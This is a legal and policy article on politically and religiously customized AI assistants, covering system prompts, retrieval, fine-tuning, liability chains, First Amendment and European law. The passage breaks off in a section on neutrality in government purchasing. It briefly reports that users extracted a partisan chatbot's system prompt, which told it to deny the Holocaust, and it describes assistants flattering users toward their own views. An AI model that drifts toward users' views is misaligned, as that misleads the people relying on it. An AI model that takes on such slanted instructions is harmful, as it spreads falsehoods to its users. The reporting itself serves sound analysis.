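# Regulation and Liability of Politically and Religiously Customized AI Assistants

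## Customized assistants and the parties responsible for them

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and writes text in ordinary conversation. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Some churches, companies, political movements and governments want an assistant that answers from their own standpoint. Such an assistant might explain baptism as Lutherans understand it or argue against affirmative action. Value customization means deliberately setting the political, moral or religious standpoint from which an assistant answers.

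Few laws deal directly with politically or religiously customized assistants. The European Union has new rules for AI and for online platforms, but *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (Kuenzler and Schmid, 2025) points out that lawmakers designed none of them to address the possibility that language models may affect citizens' basic worldviews. American courts and agencies mostly apply older law on free speech, deceptive business practices, discrimination and injury. China requires assistants offered to its public to follow values set by the state. In all of these systems, how the law applies depends heavily on who set an assistant's standpoint and whether they meant to.

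### What counts as value customization

The word "deliberately" carries most of the weight in the definition, because several other things also make an assistant's answers vary or lean.

Memory is the easiest to separate from value customization. *Concepts in AI Governance* (Berrick and Gray, 2025), an issue brief from the US non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, defines personalization as features that adapt a system to one user's preferences, behavior, history or context. In one of its examples, a user tells Meta AI about being vegan, and the assistant takes this into account when it next suggests a recipe. Meta does not take a position on eating animals by offering this feature. The same is true of a vendor whose assistant remembers that a user keeps kosher. If the vendor instructed the assistant to treat Jewish dietary law as binding whenever anyone asked about food, that would be value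 customization.

Berrick and Gray also distinguish personalization from personality, meaning human-like traits such as humor or skepticism. ChatGPT users can pick a base style and tone and adjust warmth and emoji use, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. An answer about abortion can become warmer without changing what position it takes, if any.

Flattery is harder to distinguish from customization. A flattering assistant drifts towards the view the user seems to hold, so a socialist and a libertarian get different answers to the same question although neither asked for that. Berrick and Gray warn that assistants may take on a user's biases in this way and reinforce them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to correct one form of flattery by including a rule against opening a reply with praise for the question in its standing instructions for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.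 A customized assistant, by contrast, keeps the same standpoint for every user unless the user openly chooses another.

Safety filters are meant to block certain kinds of content, such as help with building weapons, regardless of the user's politics. The advocacy group Blue Square Alliance reports that the far-right social network Gab developed its own AI to challenge what its creators call the "censorship" of mainstream tools, so to them the filter looks like a political choice. Their view has some merit, since Kuenzler and Schmid note that extra training meant to limit certain kinds of content can inadvertently introduce more bias.

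Slant is a consistent lean in answers towards one political or religious side, whether intended or not. Kuenzler and Schmid trace it to a model's algorithms and training data, and in some cases to deliberate decisions by AI companies. In May 2026 a consortium of researchers from Brigham Young, Notre Dame, Baylor and Yeshiva universities reported significant biases and gaps in how AI models handle religion, as Baylor University announced in *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026). In an older, more anecdotal complaint from before Gab had a chatbot, described by the Daily Dot, ChatGPT declined to write a positive poem about Donald Trump on the ground that it could not produce partisan content, then wrote one about Joe Biden. One pair of answers is weak evidence of slant, because a model's output varies from one try to the next, and it is no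 evidence that anybody intended the result. Testers can measure slant from answers alone, but proof of intent has to come from elsewhere, usually from how the vendor built the assistant.

### Four methods and the records they leave

The cheapest method is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions given to a model before the user writes anything. It leaves the model itself unchanged, so the old behavior returns if the vendor deletes the instructions. A system prompt is strong evidence because the vendor has written down in ordinary language what it wanted. The instructions can be blunt, as with Arya, the default chatbot on Gab's AI platform. Soon after the platform's launch in early 2024, people drew out Arya's instructions with prompts designed for the purpose. The output included "You believe the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated" and "You are against vaccines", according to Gilbert,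 in *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust*. A court would still want the file from Gab's own servers, because chatbots can make things up, including their own instructions. It would need the version in force on the day of the disputed answer, since a vendor can rewrite a system prompt in a minute.

Vendors often offer prompts as menu options. Gloo, an American company that sells technology to churches and other religious organizations, lets its customers add a "tradition" to each request: evangelical, Catholic, mainline Protestant or not faith-specific. If the customer leaves the field empty, the system takes a general Christian perspective. Gloo's *Completions V2* documentation describes the tradition as a prompt-level setting that does not guarantee any particular doctrinal position. A sample response that Gloo publishes for programmers includes the model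 used, the model's family and the entry "tradition: evangelical". If a customer keeps such records, an investigator could later determine which tradition the customer had requested for a given answer.

A second method, called retrieval-augmented generation, leaves the model unchanged and controls the texts it answers from. The vendor or its customer uploads a collection of texts, software searches them for passages relevant to the user's question, and the model uses those passages to write its answer. Magisterium AI, a Catholic assistant from the private company Longbeard, is a well-known case. The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025) put its sources at 27,000 documents connected to the church and reported the company's claim of up to 100,000 monthly users. A model needs far more text than that to learn to write, so the document count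 presumably describes the collection that the assistant searches. Such a collection is good evidence of the standpoint a vendor intended, but it cannot prove that the answers kept to that standpoint. The National Catholic Reporter complained that Magisterium AI does not always give the correct teaching of the church.

The technical reasons for such misses are fairly ordinary. As Gloo's *Grounded Completions* documentation describes it, the software gives the model three excerpts by default and ten at most, and the model writes the rest. Gloo warns that grounding reduces fabrication but does not verify that a given sentence appears in the sources. Citations are off unless the customer turns them on. If a customer forgets to name its own collection, the software uses a shared one that Gloo assembled. A Lutheran parish could therefore give out answers from texts it never chose, and the request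 log would record a missing collection name rather than a decision to use the shared texts.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on selected examples. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the resulting lean remains when any system prompt is removed and can appear on questions the examples never covered. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that what a model learns in training may carry over to new situations in ways its trainers did not intend. Fine-tuning also leaves the record that is hardest to read, because nobody can open a file of weights and find an instruction about abortion. An investigator would need the training examples, the guidance for the people who wrote or graded them, and the company's internal messages.

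Advertising can be unclear about which method a vendor used. Gloo's *AI for Christ* page for its product Faith Assistant describes using the "Ask Anything" videos of Concordia Lutheran Church to "train the AI", creating what Gloo calls the first Lutheran GPT model. "Train" here could mean fine-tuning a model or loading the videos into a searchable collection. A lawyer requesting documents would have to find out which method Gloo used.

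User settings, the last of the four, leave the choice to the person asking. The Carebility app offers an AI coach whose users can select none, Christian, Jewish, Buddhist, Muslim or other, according to its help page *Set Your Religious Content Preference*. Users who don't change the default get no religious content, the reverse of Gloo's arrangement. The saved choice is evidence that the user asked for the standpoint, which helps a vendor accused of imposing one. It does not settle everything, because the vendor still decided what an answer for a "Muslim" user would contain. Storing the choice also raises a privacy issue. The Future of Privacy Forum notes in *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems* that details about a user's religious beliefs can count as sensitive data under US privacy laws, some of which require the user's opt-in consent.

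### From the model developer to the user

Most customized assistants are the work of more than one organization. The model developer trains the underlying language model. The vendor customizes an assistant and offers it to customers, and may or may not be the same company. The deployer is the organization that puts the assistant to use with its members, staff, voters or customers. Last comes the user, who types the questions. (The EU AI Act assigns its duties through definitions of its own, which overlap with these only in part.)

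Some products have more than one vendor between the model developer and the user. Gloo offers a model called "gloo-anthropic-claude-opus-5.5", which Anthropic trained and Gloo wrapped in its own layer. Gloo's customers then build further products on the platform. Skytland's *The Platform Built for Developers Who Care What Their AI Does* reports that the Nitrogen Urban Network has launched seven apps there, the latest of which connects church leaders with members of their congregations. Gloo and the network are both vendors in that chain, and either of them, or Anthropic, could have caused a slanted answer. If a customer lets Gloo pick the model for each request, the model developer may also change from one answer to the next.

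Sometimes the deployer does the customizing. Equip, a service that writes sermon outlines, devotionals and social media posts, asks each church for its faith tradition, denomination and a statement of doctrine. Equip's *Admin Settings* help page gives the example of Grace Evangelical Free Church, which uploads a three-page statement of faith covering topics including believer's baptism and the premillennial return of Christ. The resulting sermon outlines emphasize teaching from specific Bible passages. A church that supplies the doctrine looks much more like a co-author of the answers than one that buys a finished product.

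Each party's statements to the next one down the line also matter. Skytland, Gloo's vice president for developers, argues that general models inherited a "secular framing" from the internet, and presents Gloo's values as part of the infrastructure rather than a mere system prompt. Yet Gloo says its tradition setting works at the prompt level. Both statements can be true, since Gloo's layer contains more than that one setting. Still, a parish council that read only the sales text might expect firmer doctrine than Gloo promises in its documentation.

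Makers also have different purposes, even when the doctrine is the same. A laboratory at Kyoto University (2026) and the company Teraverse, whose earlier projects include a Buddhist AI, developed a Protestant Catechism-Bot largely for Japanese people who are curious about Christianity but unfamiliar with it. An error in that bot misinforms a curious reader, but the same error in an app that a congregation uses for guidance could lead a believer to act on it, and the people responsible would find it harder to call the error harmless.

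### What OpenAI lets vendors and users change

A model developer can restrict what everyone further along the chain may do. OpenAI does so in the *Model Spec*, its public rules for how its models should behave, which rank instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. Next come OpenAI's system-level rules, then the vendor's instructions (OpenAI calls the vendor the "developer"), then the user's, and finally guidelines, which context alone is enough to override.

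Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), objectivity is a user-level default. The assistant should describe significant views fairly and take no side on most moral and political questions unless a vendor or user explicitly instructs it otherwise. In one example, a vendor tells the model to answer as someone opposing affirmative action, and a user then asks whether it believes in affirmative action. The compliant answer begins with "No" and gives an argument. The usual neutral reply would violate the spec because the vendor's instruction outranks the default. OpenAI adds that the user may not know about the instruction, and that it generally allows vendors this latitude, short of some forms of intentional deception. It encourages vendors to be open with users about the rules behind a model's behavior but does not require it.

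Some limits hold for every vendor. OpenAI prohibits using its models for persecution, manipulation or eroding participation in civic processes, and its separate usage policies, which also cover elections, apply too. The rules are stricter inside ChatGPT, where outsiders can publish customized versions known as custom GPTs. Where users expect objectivity, the assistant must not let third-party customization introduce biases or omissions that could undermine their ability to form informed opinions. The wording alone leaves it unclear whether an openly labelled socialist custom GPT would break this rule. That seems to depend on whether its users expect objectivity, and presumably few would.

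 An openly partisan custom GPT would therefore probably pass, and one that posed as a neutral guide would not.

OpenAI has also pledged never to use its own system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, and it restated this pledge in March 2026. Such a public promise can have legal force in the United States under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*. It revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026, and its summaries of the changes list none to the rules on viewpoint.

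### Four example assistants

Four hypothetical assistants cover most of the situations the law must handle. The church assistant comes from a small vendor that adapts another company's model to one church's doctrine and sells it to parishes and families. The party assistant argues for the programme of the political party that offers it to voters. The adjustable assistant is a general product whose users choose a political or religious standpoint in the settings. The state-values assistant can be offered only if it follows values set by a government.

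| Assistant | Who chooses the standpoint | Vendor | Deployer | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church assistant | The vendor, following the church's doctrine | A small company using another company's model | A parish, or nobody where a family buys directly | Parishioners and families |
| Party assistant | The party | The party or its contractor | The party | Voters |
| Adjustable assistant | Each user, from the vendor's menu | Often the model developer itself | Often nobody; sometimes an employer or school | The general public |
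| State-values assistant | A government | Any company that wants to enter that market | The same company or its business customers | The public in that country |

Equip closely resembles the church assistant, and Carebility closely resembles the adjustable one. Arya is openly partisan, like the party assistant, but Gab, the company behind it, does not stand in elections.

### Basic legal vocabulary

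A protected characteristic is a trait, such as religion, on which discrimination law forbids unequal treatment. Political opinion is often not protected. The main US federal discrimination statutes omit it, though some state and local laws include it. These laws address how people are treated rather than what opinions a text expresses. The church assistant is stating doctrine when it explains why its church considers other religions mistaken, but a landlord who uses the same assistant to screen out Muslim tenants is treating people unequally.

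In free speech law, viewpoint discrimination is government action that favors or burdens speech because of the opinion it expresses. For example, a city discriminates by viewpoint if it bans only socialist posters from its buses. American courts are far more hostile to such a rule than to a ban on all political posters, which restricts a subject rather than an opinion.

Both examples involve a city because the free speech and religion clauses of the US Constitution bind government but not private companies. A user who dislikes the party assistant's answers therefore has no First Amendment claim against the party or its vendor, but the vendor may have one against a state that tries to dictate those answers. Ordinary statutes, such as discrimination and consumer protection laws, can bind companies directly.

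Preemption means that federal law overrides conflicting state law in the United States. If a state required the adjustable assistant to offer certain standpoints, but a valid federal statute barred states from imposing such requirements, the state's requirement would be unenforceable, however sensible it was.

Liability for harm comes in two main forms. Under fault-based liability, such as negligence, an injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability has no such requirement. For a defective product, the injured person must prove the defect and the harm it caused, and the maker's carefulness is not in itself a defense. Claimants often plead both. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over the suicide of a 14-year-old user of companion chatbots, the plaintiff brought negligence and product liability claims, and a federal court in Florida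 let them go forward in May 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A negligence claim over the church assistant would depend on how carefully the vendor tested its answers, while in a product liability claim, the claimant would first have to establish that an answer, or the software behind it, is a defective product.

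## Whether an assistant's answers are protected speech

Suppose an American state passed a law requiring every AI assistant to give balanced answers on politics, or a law forbidding assistants to defend socialism. A vendor would challenge either law under the First Amendment, and its lawyers would have to defend four claims:

1. An assistant's answers are expression.
2. The vendor speaks through the answers, or users have a right to receive them.
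3. Choosing an assistant's values is editorial judgment, like an editor's choice of what to print.
4. Government has no legitimate interest in balancing the opinions of private speakers.

The Supreme Court has accepted the claim about balance many times. Courts have barely begun to address whether a chatbot's answers are expression, and most of the scholarly disagreement is about that question.

### Newspapers, malls, parades and feeds

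The argument starts from *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader, was running for the Florida legislature when the Miami Herald printed editorials opposing his candidacy. A Florida statute gave criticized candidates the right to a free reply in the same newspaper, and Tornillo demanded one. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the statute, reasoning that editors decide what goes into a newspaper and that Florida could not substitute its judgment for theirs.

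In *PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980), the US Supreme Court ruled against the owner of a California mall. High school students had set up a table there to collect signatures against a United Nations resolution on Zionism, and a guard told them to leave. California's supreme court held that the state constitution entitled them to stay. The US Supreme Court found no violation of the owner's own speech rights, since shoppers were unlikely to mistake the students' views for the owner's, and the owner could put up a sign disowning them. According to Midpage's case summary *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the owner's forum was not expressive activity. The Court reasoned similarly in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), which concerned law schools that did not want to host military recruiters.

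The Supreme Court treated a parade differently from a mall in *Hurley* (1995). A private veterans' group ran Boston's St. Patrick's Day parade and refused to let a gay, lesbian and bisexual group march under its own banner. The Massachusetts courts ordered the organizers to admit the group. The Supreme Court reversed, again unanimously, because a parade conveys a message and each marching unit changes it. The organizers had let in almost everybody else, but the Court held that they did not forfeit the right to leave out a message by being lenient about admission.

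Prager University, a conservative media non-profit, brought a First Amendment claim against YouTube for hiding some of its videos from viewers who turned on a filter for mature content and for blocking advertising on some videos. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), a federal appeals court rejected the claim because YouTube, despite its size, is a private company, as the vendor of an assistant usually is.

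The case closest to AI is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large social media companies remove, demote or label users' posts. Texas forbade them to "censor" a post because of its viewpoint. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both laws. One appeals court sided with the platforms, while another upheld the Texas law, reasoning that content moderation is "not speech." The Supreme Court sent both cases back because NetChoice had challenged the laws in their entirety and neither appeals court had worked out everything the laws covered, such as direct messaging.

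Strictly speaking, neither side won, but the Court also explained how to analyze main feeds such as Facebook's News Feed. It said that a platform that ranks and removes posts under its own standards is compiling an expressive product, much as the parade organizers did, and that Texas was unlikely to succeed in enforcing its law against those choices.

Only five of the nine justices joined that part of the opinion, and one of the five, Amy Coney Barrett, wrote separately about software. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* reprints the passage. If people at a platform decide to remove posts promoting a candidate and write an algorithm to find them, Barrett would protect that decision even though software does most of the deleting. She might treat an algorithm differently if it shows each user whatever that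 user will probably like. She also asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell a large language model to remove "hateful" content and let it determine what is hateful. Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, raised similar doubts. Without Barrett's vote, the Court may not have a majority for protecting choices that a company leaves to AI.

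### Whether the answers are expression

Salib (2024) argues that an assistant's answers are nobody's speech and that no one is communicating anything when a language model produces text. Lawfare describes two other arguments for the same conclusion. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argue that machine output lacks "speech certainty", because no human speaker knows what a model will produce as it produces it. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that the models lack communicative intent.

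These arguments rest on a real feature of how the models work. Months after a developer releases a model's weights, a stranger's question can produce a paragraph that nobody at the company has read. The arguments also appeal to regulators because, if outputs are not speech, a legislature can write safety rules for them much as it does for cars.

On the other side, Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, compares developers to publishers who set an editorial direction. Like a developer, the owner of a libertarian magazine does not know in advance what next month's articles will say. The Supreme Court also held in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) that video games, whose content depends partly on the player, are protected expression because they communicate ideas through dialogue, plot, and the player's interaction with the game's world.

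In *A Free Speech Dilemma*, Mwafulirwa (2026) argues that courts should use evidence to decide whether an assistant's answers are protected speech. They would consider how much of the training data people wrote, whether outputs can be traced to human sources, and how much human prompts shape the result. Mwafulirwa concludes that the outputs of current chatbots are still linked to people, though those of later chatbots might not be.

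Value customization makes it harder to argue that an assistant's answers are not protected speech. Salib's argument for that position is strongest when a general model answers a question on which its developer never took a view. It is weaker when a vendor has written "argue against affirmative action" into a system prompt, because a person then chose the message and used the model to deliver it, even though the model generates the wording of each answer.

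### *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and the rulings since

The first American court to face the question, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, declined to answer it in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's suicide. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because the chatbot's output was speech that users had a right to receive.

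The First Amendment can apply even to a private lawsuit, such as one brought by a bereaved mother, because a court that awards damages for speech is using state power. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) traces this rule to *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which an Alabama jury had awarded an official $500,000 over an advertisement containing factual errors.

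Judge Anne Conway ruled that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, just as a beer vendor in an older case could challenge a rule that kept young men from buying beer. But the company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and Conway was "not prepared" to hold that it was at that stage. The defendants had compared the chatbot to video game characters and to people on social media, but they had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Conway wanted to know how chatbots resemble protected media and found Barrett's question about handing the reins to an AI tool instructive.

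AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls the result a mistake and points out that Barrett was writing about software that sorts other people's posts, whereas a chatbot produces its own words. That seems a fair objection to Conway's use of the concurrence, but it does not provide the explanation the judge had asked the defendants for.

They never got to supply it themselves. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The parties settled in January 2026, so, according to *The Listener's First Amendment*, no appeals court has reviewed the question. The same article contrasts *Garcia*, where the trial court would not yet call chatbot output speech, with *Walters v. OpenAI*. In *Walters*, a Georgia trial court applied ordinary defamation law to a radio host's complaint about a false ChatGPT answer,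 as though the answer were a publisher's speech. OpenAI won that case in 2025.

Rulings in 2026 addressed the question only indirectly. In August, a federal court in San Jose held that the First Amendment protects platforms when they block speech but not when they recommend it. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) reports the ruling and calls the distinction indefensible. An assistant that writes an answer is neither blocking nor recommending speech, though a state would probably compare it to recommending.

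In September a federal judge, citing the First Amendment, stopped Montana from enforcing its law against undisclosed AI in political advertisements (Charles, 2026, *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes*). The ruling helps campaigners who use AI to make their own messages. It does not settle whether the First Amendment protects a model's answer to a voter's question when nobody checks the text first. xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, lost another ruling in September, but Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) reports that the court based its decision on the company's delay of almost three months in suing.

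A pending case may produce a clearer answer. A widow whose husband died in a mass shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. She has asked a federal court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The facts are very unfavorable to OpenAI, and a ruling on them might offer little guidance on an assistant that merely argues for lower taxes.

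### The vendor's speech and the user's right to receive it

A chatbot has no rights of its own, as Conway said in a footnote citing a 1983 decision. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* discusses that decision, which involved a "talking" cat whose owners had objected to a business license. If a chatbot's answers are protected, someone else must hold the right, and there are two candidates.

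Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that a model's creators may be speaking through it and that users have a right to listen, as Henderson summarizes in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023). They base the users' right on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The case is useful to vendors because the senders were largely foreign and had little claim to First Amendment rights, yet the American readers' right to receive the material was enough to defeat the law.

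Corbin Barthold made the same point at a September 2026 panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), saying that Aristotle has no First Amendment rights but that Americans have a right to read him. Barthold works for NetChoice, which has an obvious interest in whether an assistant's answers are protected speech.

The analogy is flawed because Aristotle was a person who meant something by his words. If Salib is right that nobody communicates through a model, a right to receive speech may not apply to its output. Conway followed this logic in the order, letting the company assert its users' rights and then considering whether there was any speech for them to receive. The listener theory removes the need to identify a speaker, but it does not prove that the output is expression.

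Defenders of protection point to the consequences of denying it. In a brief in *Garcia*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two digital rights groups, argued for protecting the various kinds of speech involved in chatbots. EFF warns that without this protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticize the administration. American judges seem very unlikely to accept such a ban, whatever they think of a model's inner workings.

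People who want more regulation tend to agree on this point. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a group that favors stronger rules for technology companies, told the same panel that much of what developers do is not expressive, but also described officials' wish to control which viewpoints people encounter as probably the largest First Amendment danger in this area. Much of the dispute over AI speech concerns dangerous advice and injured users, and a law that dictates an assistant's politics is much easier to challenge than one that addresses those harms.

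### Whether choosing values is editing

In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) treats selecting training data, setting alignment objectives and shaping guardrails as editorial choices of the kind recognized in *Moody*. In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller similarly opposes a Federal Trade Commission proposal on "steering" chatbots, arguing that what the agency calls steering is simply editing.

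This lumps together choices that look quite different. A Catholic vendor that picks the church documents its assistant searches is compiling a collection, so the comparison with a feed or an anthology works well. A system prompt setting out a doctrine is even easier to treat as speech, because the vendor wrote it. A developer that scrapes a large part of the internet for training text also makes choices, but many of them are about cost and quality, and it would be hard to argue that those express a political message.

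A deeper problem with the platform analogy is that platforms arrange other people's speech, while an assistant composes its own text. In one way this difference favors vendors. The Miami Herald's own editorials are protected without any theory about compilation, and parishioners who use the church assistant will attribute its answers to the church or its vendor, whereas the shoppers in *PruneYard* could see that the students had nothing to do with the mall.

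In another respect, the difference hurts vendors. A post exists before a platform ranks it, so somebody could in principle read it first, but an assistant's answer does not exist until a user asks for it, and the same question may get a different answer the next day. A newspaper editor who approves a false article knows what it says, whereas a vendor learns of a bad answer only afterwards, if at all.

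Tone uses this to argue for protection. Because developers cannot review every output, he says, the threat of liability would push them to block whole subjects, and more speech would be lost than if a newspaper faced the same threat. The argument is persuasive for medical and home-repair advice, but it does less to show that a particular unforeseen sentence was the developer's own expression.

Courts could reconcile much of this by distinguishing the standpoint a vendor chooses from the individual answers its assistant generates. The vendor of the church assistant chose Lutheran teaching on baptism, but not the answer that misquoted the catechism. A law dictating the standpoint overrides the vendor's decision, so pointing out that the vendor could not foresee particular answers is a weak reply to its objection. Foreseeability matters much more in a lawsuit over one harmful answer.

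A company that calls its model's slant an accident of training can hardly also call it an editorial choice, and Barrett's doubts apply fully to such unintended slant. Evidence of intent can therefore both hurt and help a vendor. A system prompt that proves the vendor slanted its assistant on purpose is also its best evidence that the First Amendment protects the slant. Deliberate neutrality is an editorial choice too, so a state could not order a neutral vendor to take sides, just as it could not order the party assistant to stop taking them.

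### Balancing opinion as a government aim

Texas openly said it wanted to correct the mix of viewpoints on large platforms. Courts often apply a fairly lenient test to laws that burden speech only incidentally, asking whether the law serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression. The U.S. Supreme Court concluded that the Texas law would fail even this test, because rebalancing the speech market itself interferes with expression. It relied partly on a 1986 case in which offering the public a greater variety of views did not justify California's attempt to make a private utility put a consumer group's material in its newsletter.

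A supporter of balanced assistants might reply that a handful of companies now answer political questions for hundreds of millions of people, which no newsletter did. The Court heard much the same argument in *Tornillo*, where defenders of Florida's law pointed to cities with only one newspaper. The Court took the concern about concentrated ownership seriously but still struck down the law.

Broadcasting is a major exception. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Court upheld a rule requiring stations to cover public issues fairly, because the airwaves had room for only a few stations and the government had to choose among applicants. The Federal Communications Commission dropped the main rule in 1987. The exception probably does not cover AI assistants, since launching one does not require a government-assigned frequency, but regulators could argue that the cost of training a leading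 model creates a different kind of scarcity.

A better objection is that a state can pursue other aims that happen to increase variety. EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* notes that government has historically been able to regulate expressive businesses to promote competition or consumer choice. The Court eventually upheld rules making cable companies carry local broadcast stations, largely because the rules protected free television from cable companies' control over which channels reached their subscribers. A law that made it easier for users to move their data between assistants would rest on this sort of reasoning, but a law requiring each assistant to praise both major parties equally would not.

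Protection also does not mean immunity. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, stresses that a law may still punish chatbot output whose content falls outside the First Amendment. Defamation is the usual example. General laws against fraud also apply to speakers. Even if courts accept all four claims, they protect a vendor's choice of standpoint much more securely than any particular statement of fact.

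### Pressure without a law

Officials who cannot order a vendor to change its assistant can still pressure the vendor informally. American lawyers call this "jawboning", and the leading recent case is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Maria Vullo, then head of New York's financial regulator, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group. The NRA also alleged that Vullo privately offered to be lenient about one insurer's unrelated violations if it reduced its business with gun groups.

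The Supreme Court unanimously let the NRA's claim go forward. Officials may criticize a speaker and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not threaten to use their legal powers to punish or suppress its views. Courts consider context, including whether the official has power over the recipient and whether the message reads as a threat. The justices ruled on allegations that had not been proven, and an appeals court later held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time.

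Under this rule, a senator may call an assistant "woke" in a speech, but an attorney general may not threaten a consumer protection case unless the assistant ranks the president higher. In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, applied the rule this way to letters from Missouri's attorney general. She argued that having the power to enforce a law does not entitle an official to threaten to enforce it in order to change how a product ranks a politician.

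The right may matter little if a vendor is unwilling to assert it. Evelyn Douek of Stanford told Platformer that the formal rule hardly matters if companies have political reasons to appease. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or did not respond. Users would struggle to sue in the vendor's place. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people who blamed federal pressure for the removal of social media posts lacked standing, because they could not link their injuries closely enough to the officials they were suing. A user who suspects that an assistant has stopped discussing a governor because of official pressure would have the same difficulty, and a system prompt can change without a public trace.

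### Europe's balancing test

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, protects a freedom similar to the First Amendment's but limits it differently. It covers the right to hold opinions and to receive and impart information and ideas "regardless of frontiers". Because the text includes the right to receive information, European lawyers don't need a case like *Lamont* to establish that right for users. The American debate has concentrated on the First Amendment, but *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (Aswad, 2026) examines AI outputs under the international right to free expression.

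The second paragraph of Article 10 allows restrictions that pass three tests. The restriction must be based on a law whose effects people can foresee. It must pursue one of the listed aims, such as public safety, the prevention of disorder, or the protection of other people's reputation or rights. And it must be "necessary in a democratic society", which the European Court of Human Rights takes to mean that it meets a pressing social need and is proportionate to that need. The court gives states some discretion, but not much over political debate.

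*NIT v. Moldova* (2022) shows the difference most clearly. Moldovan law required broadcasters to report the news with political balance. The regulator found that the television channel NIT kept favoring the Communist Party and, after a series of lighter penalties, revoked its license. The European court found no violation. It accepted that a state may legitimately protect a variety of opinion in the media, then considered whether the procedures had been fair and whether the penalty was excessive. In *Moody*, the American court rejected a similar aim at the outset.

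The NIT ruling does not establish that a European state could require balance from every assistant, because the court examined the rule as applied to a licensed broadcaster with national coverage. A state would have to explain why users of an assistant, who can switch to another, need the same protection as viewers in a television market with few channels. It would also need to show that a milder measure, such as a clear label, would not be enough.

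### The party assistant and the adjustable assistant

The party assistant has about as strong a claim to protection as an AI product can have in the United States, because a political party chose the message, wrote it into the system prompt and put its name on the product. A law requiring the assistant to present rival programmes as favorably as the party's own would closely resemble Florida's right-of-reply law. A ban only on assistants that argue for socialist parties would discriminate by viewpoint and keep voters from hearing an argument they had asked for.

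A party's claim that its assistant's answers are its own speech gets weaker as it delegates more of the work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* describes a thought experiment in which someone tells an autonomous system only to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI", and the system decides whom to target, what to write and where to post it. A party that told its assistant only to "win votes" would have trouble showing that the resulting arguments were its own. It would have to rely on voters' right to receive those arguments, which would depend on a court's willingness to treat the output as speech.

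The vendor of the adjustable assistant makes a different kind of choice when it draws up a menu and decides what a "conservative" or "Buddhist" answer should contain. The menu is a compilation, and under *Moody* a state probably could not order the vendor to add or delete a standpoint. But the justices left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds whose algorithms respond solely to users' behavior. If the vendor dropped the menu and let users describe any standpoint in their own words, a state could argue that the vendor had no message and was closer to a mall owner.

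That argument is flawed because the owner in *PruneYard* only had to tolerate the students and their table, while a vendor forced to accept every viewpoint would have to supply the assistant that writes the petition. The user's rights would matter more in such a case, because the state would be blocking a particular view the user asked for.

Under Article 10, a European state would find it hard to justify a duty of balance for the party assistant, because users know that it presents a party's views. The state could more plausibly justify one for a widely used adjustable assistant. But such an assistant already offers several standpoints, which provides some of the variety that Moldova was trying to protect, and the state would have to show why that was not enough.

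## Neutrality as a condition of government purchasing

A government that buys an assistant for its own staff has more freedom than one that regulates everybody's assistants. Under *Moody v. NetChoice*, an American state probably could not order private vendors to balance the opinions in their products, but no agency has to buy a product it considers slanted. Since July 2025 the US federal government has made neutrality a condition of its purchases of language models. This condition is hard for a contracting officer to check because people use "neutral" to mean at least three different things.

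### Three meanings of neutrality

Take the question of whether voters should have to show photo identification.

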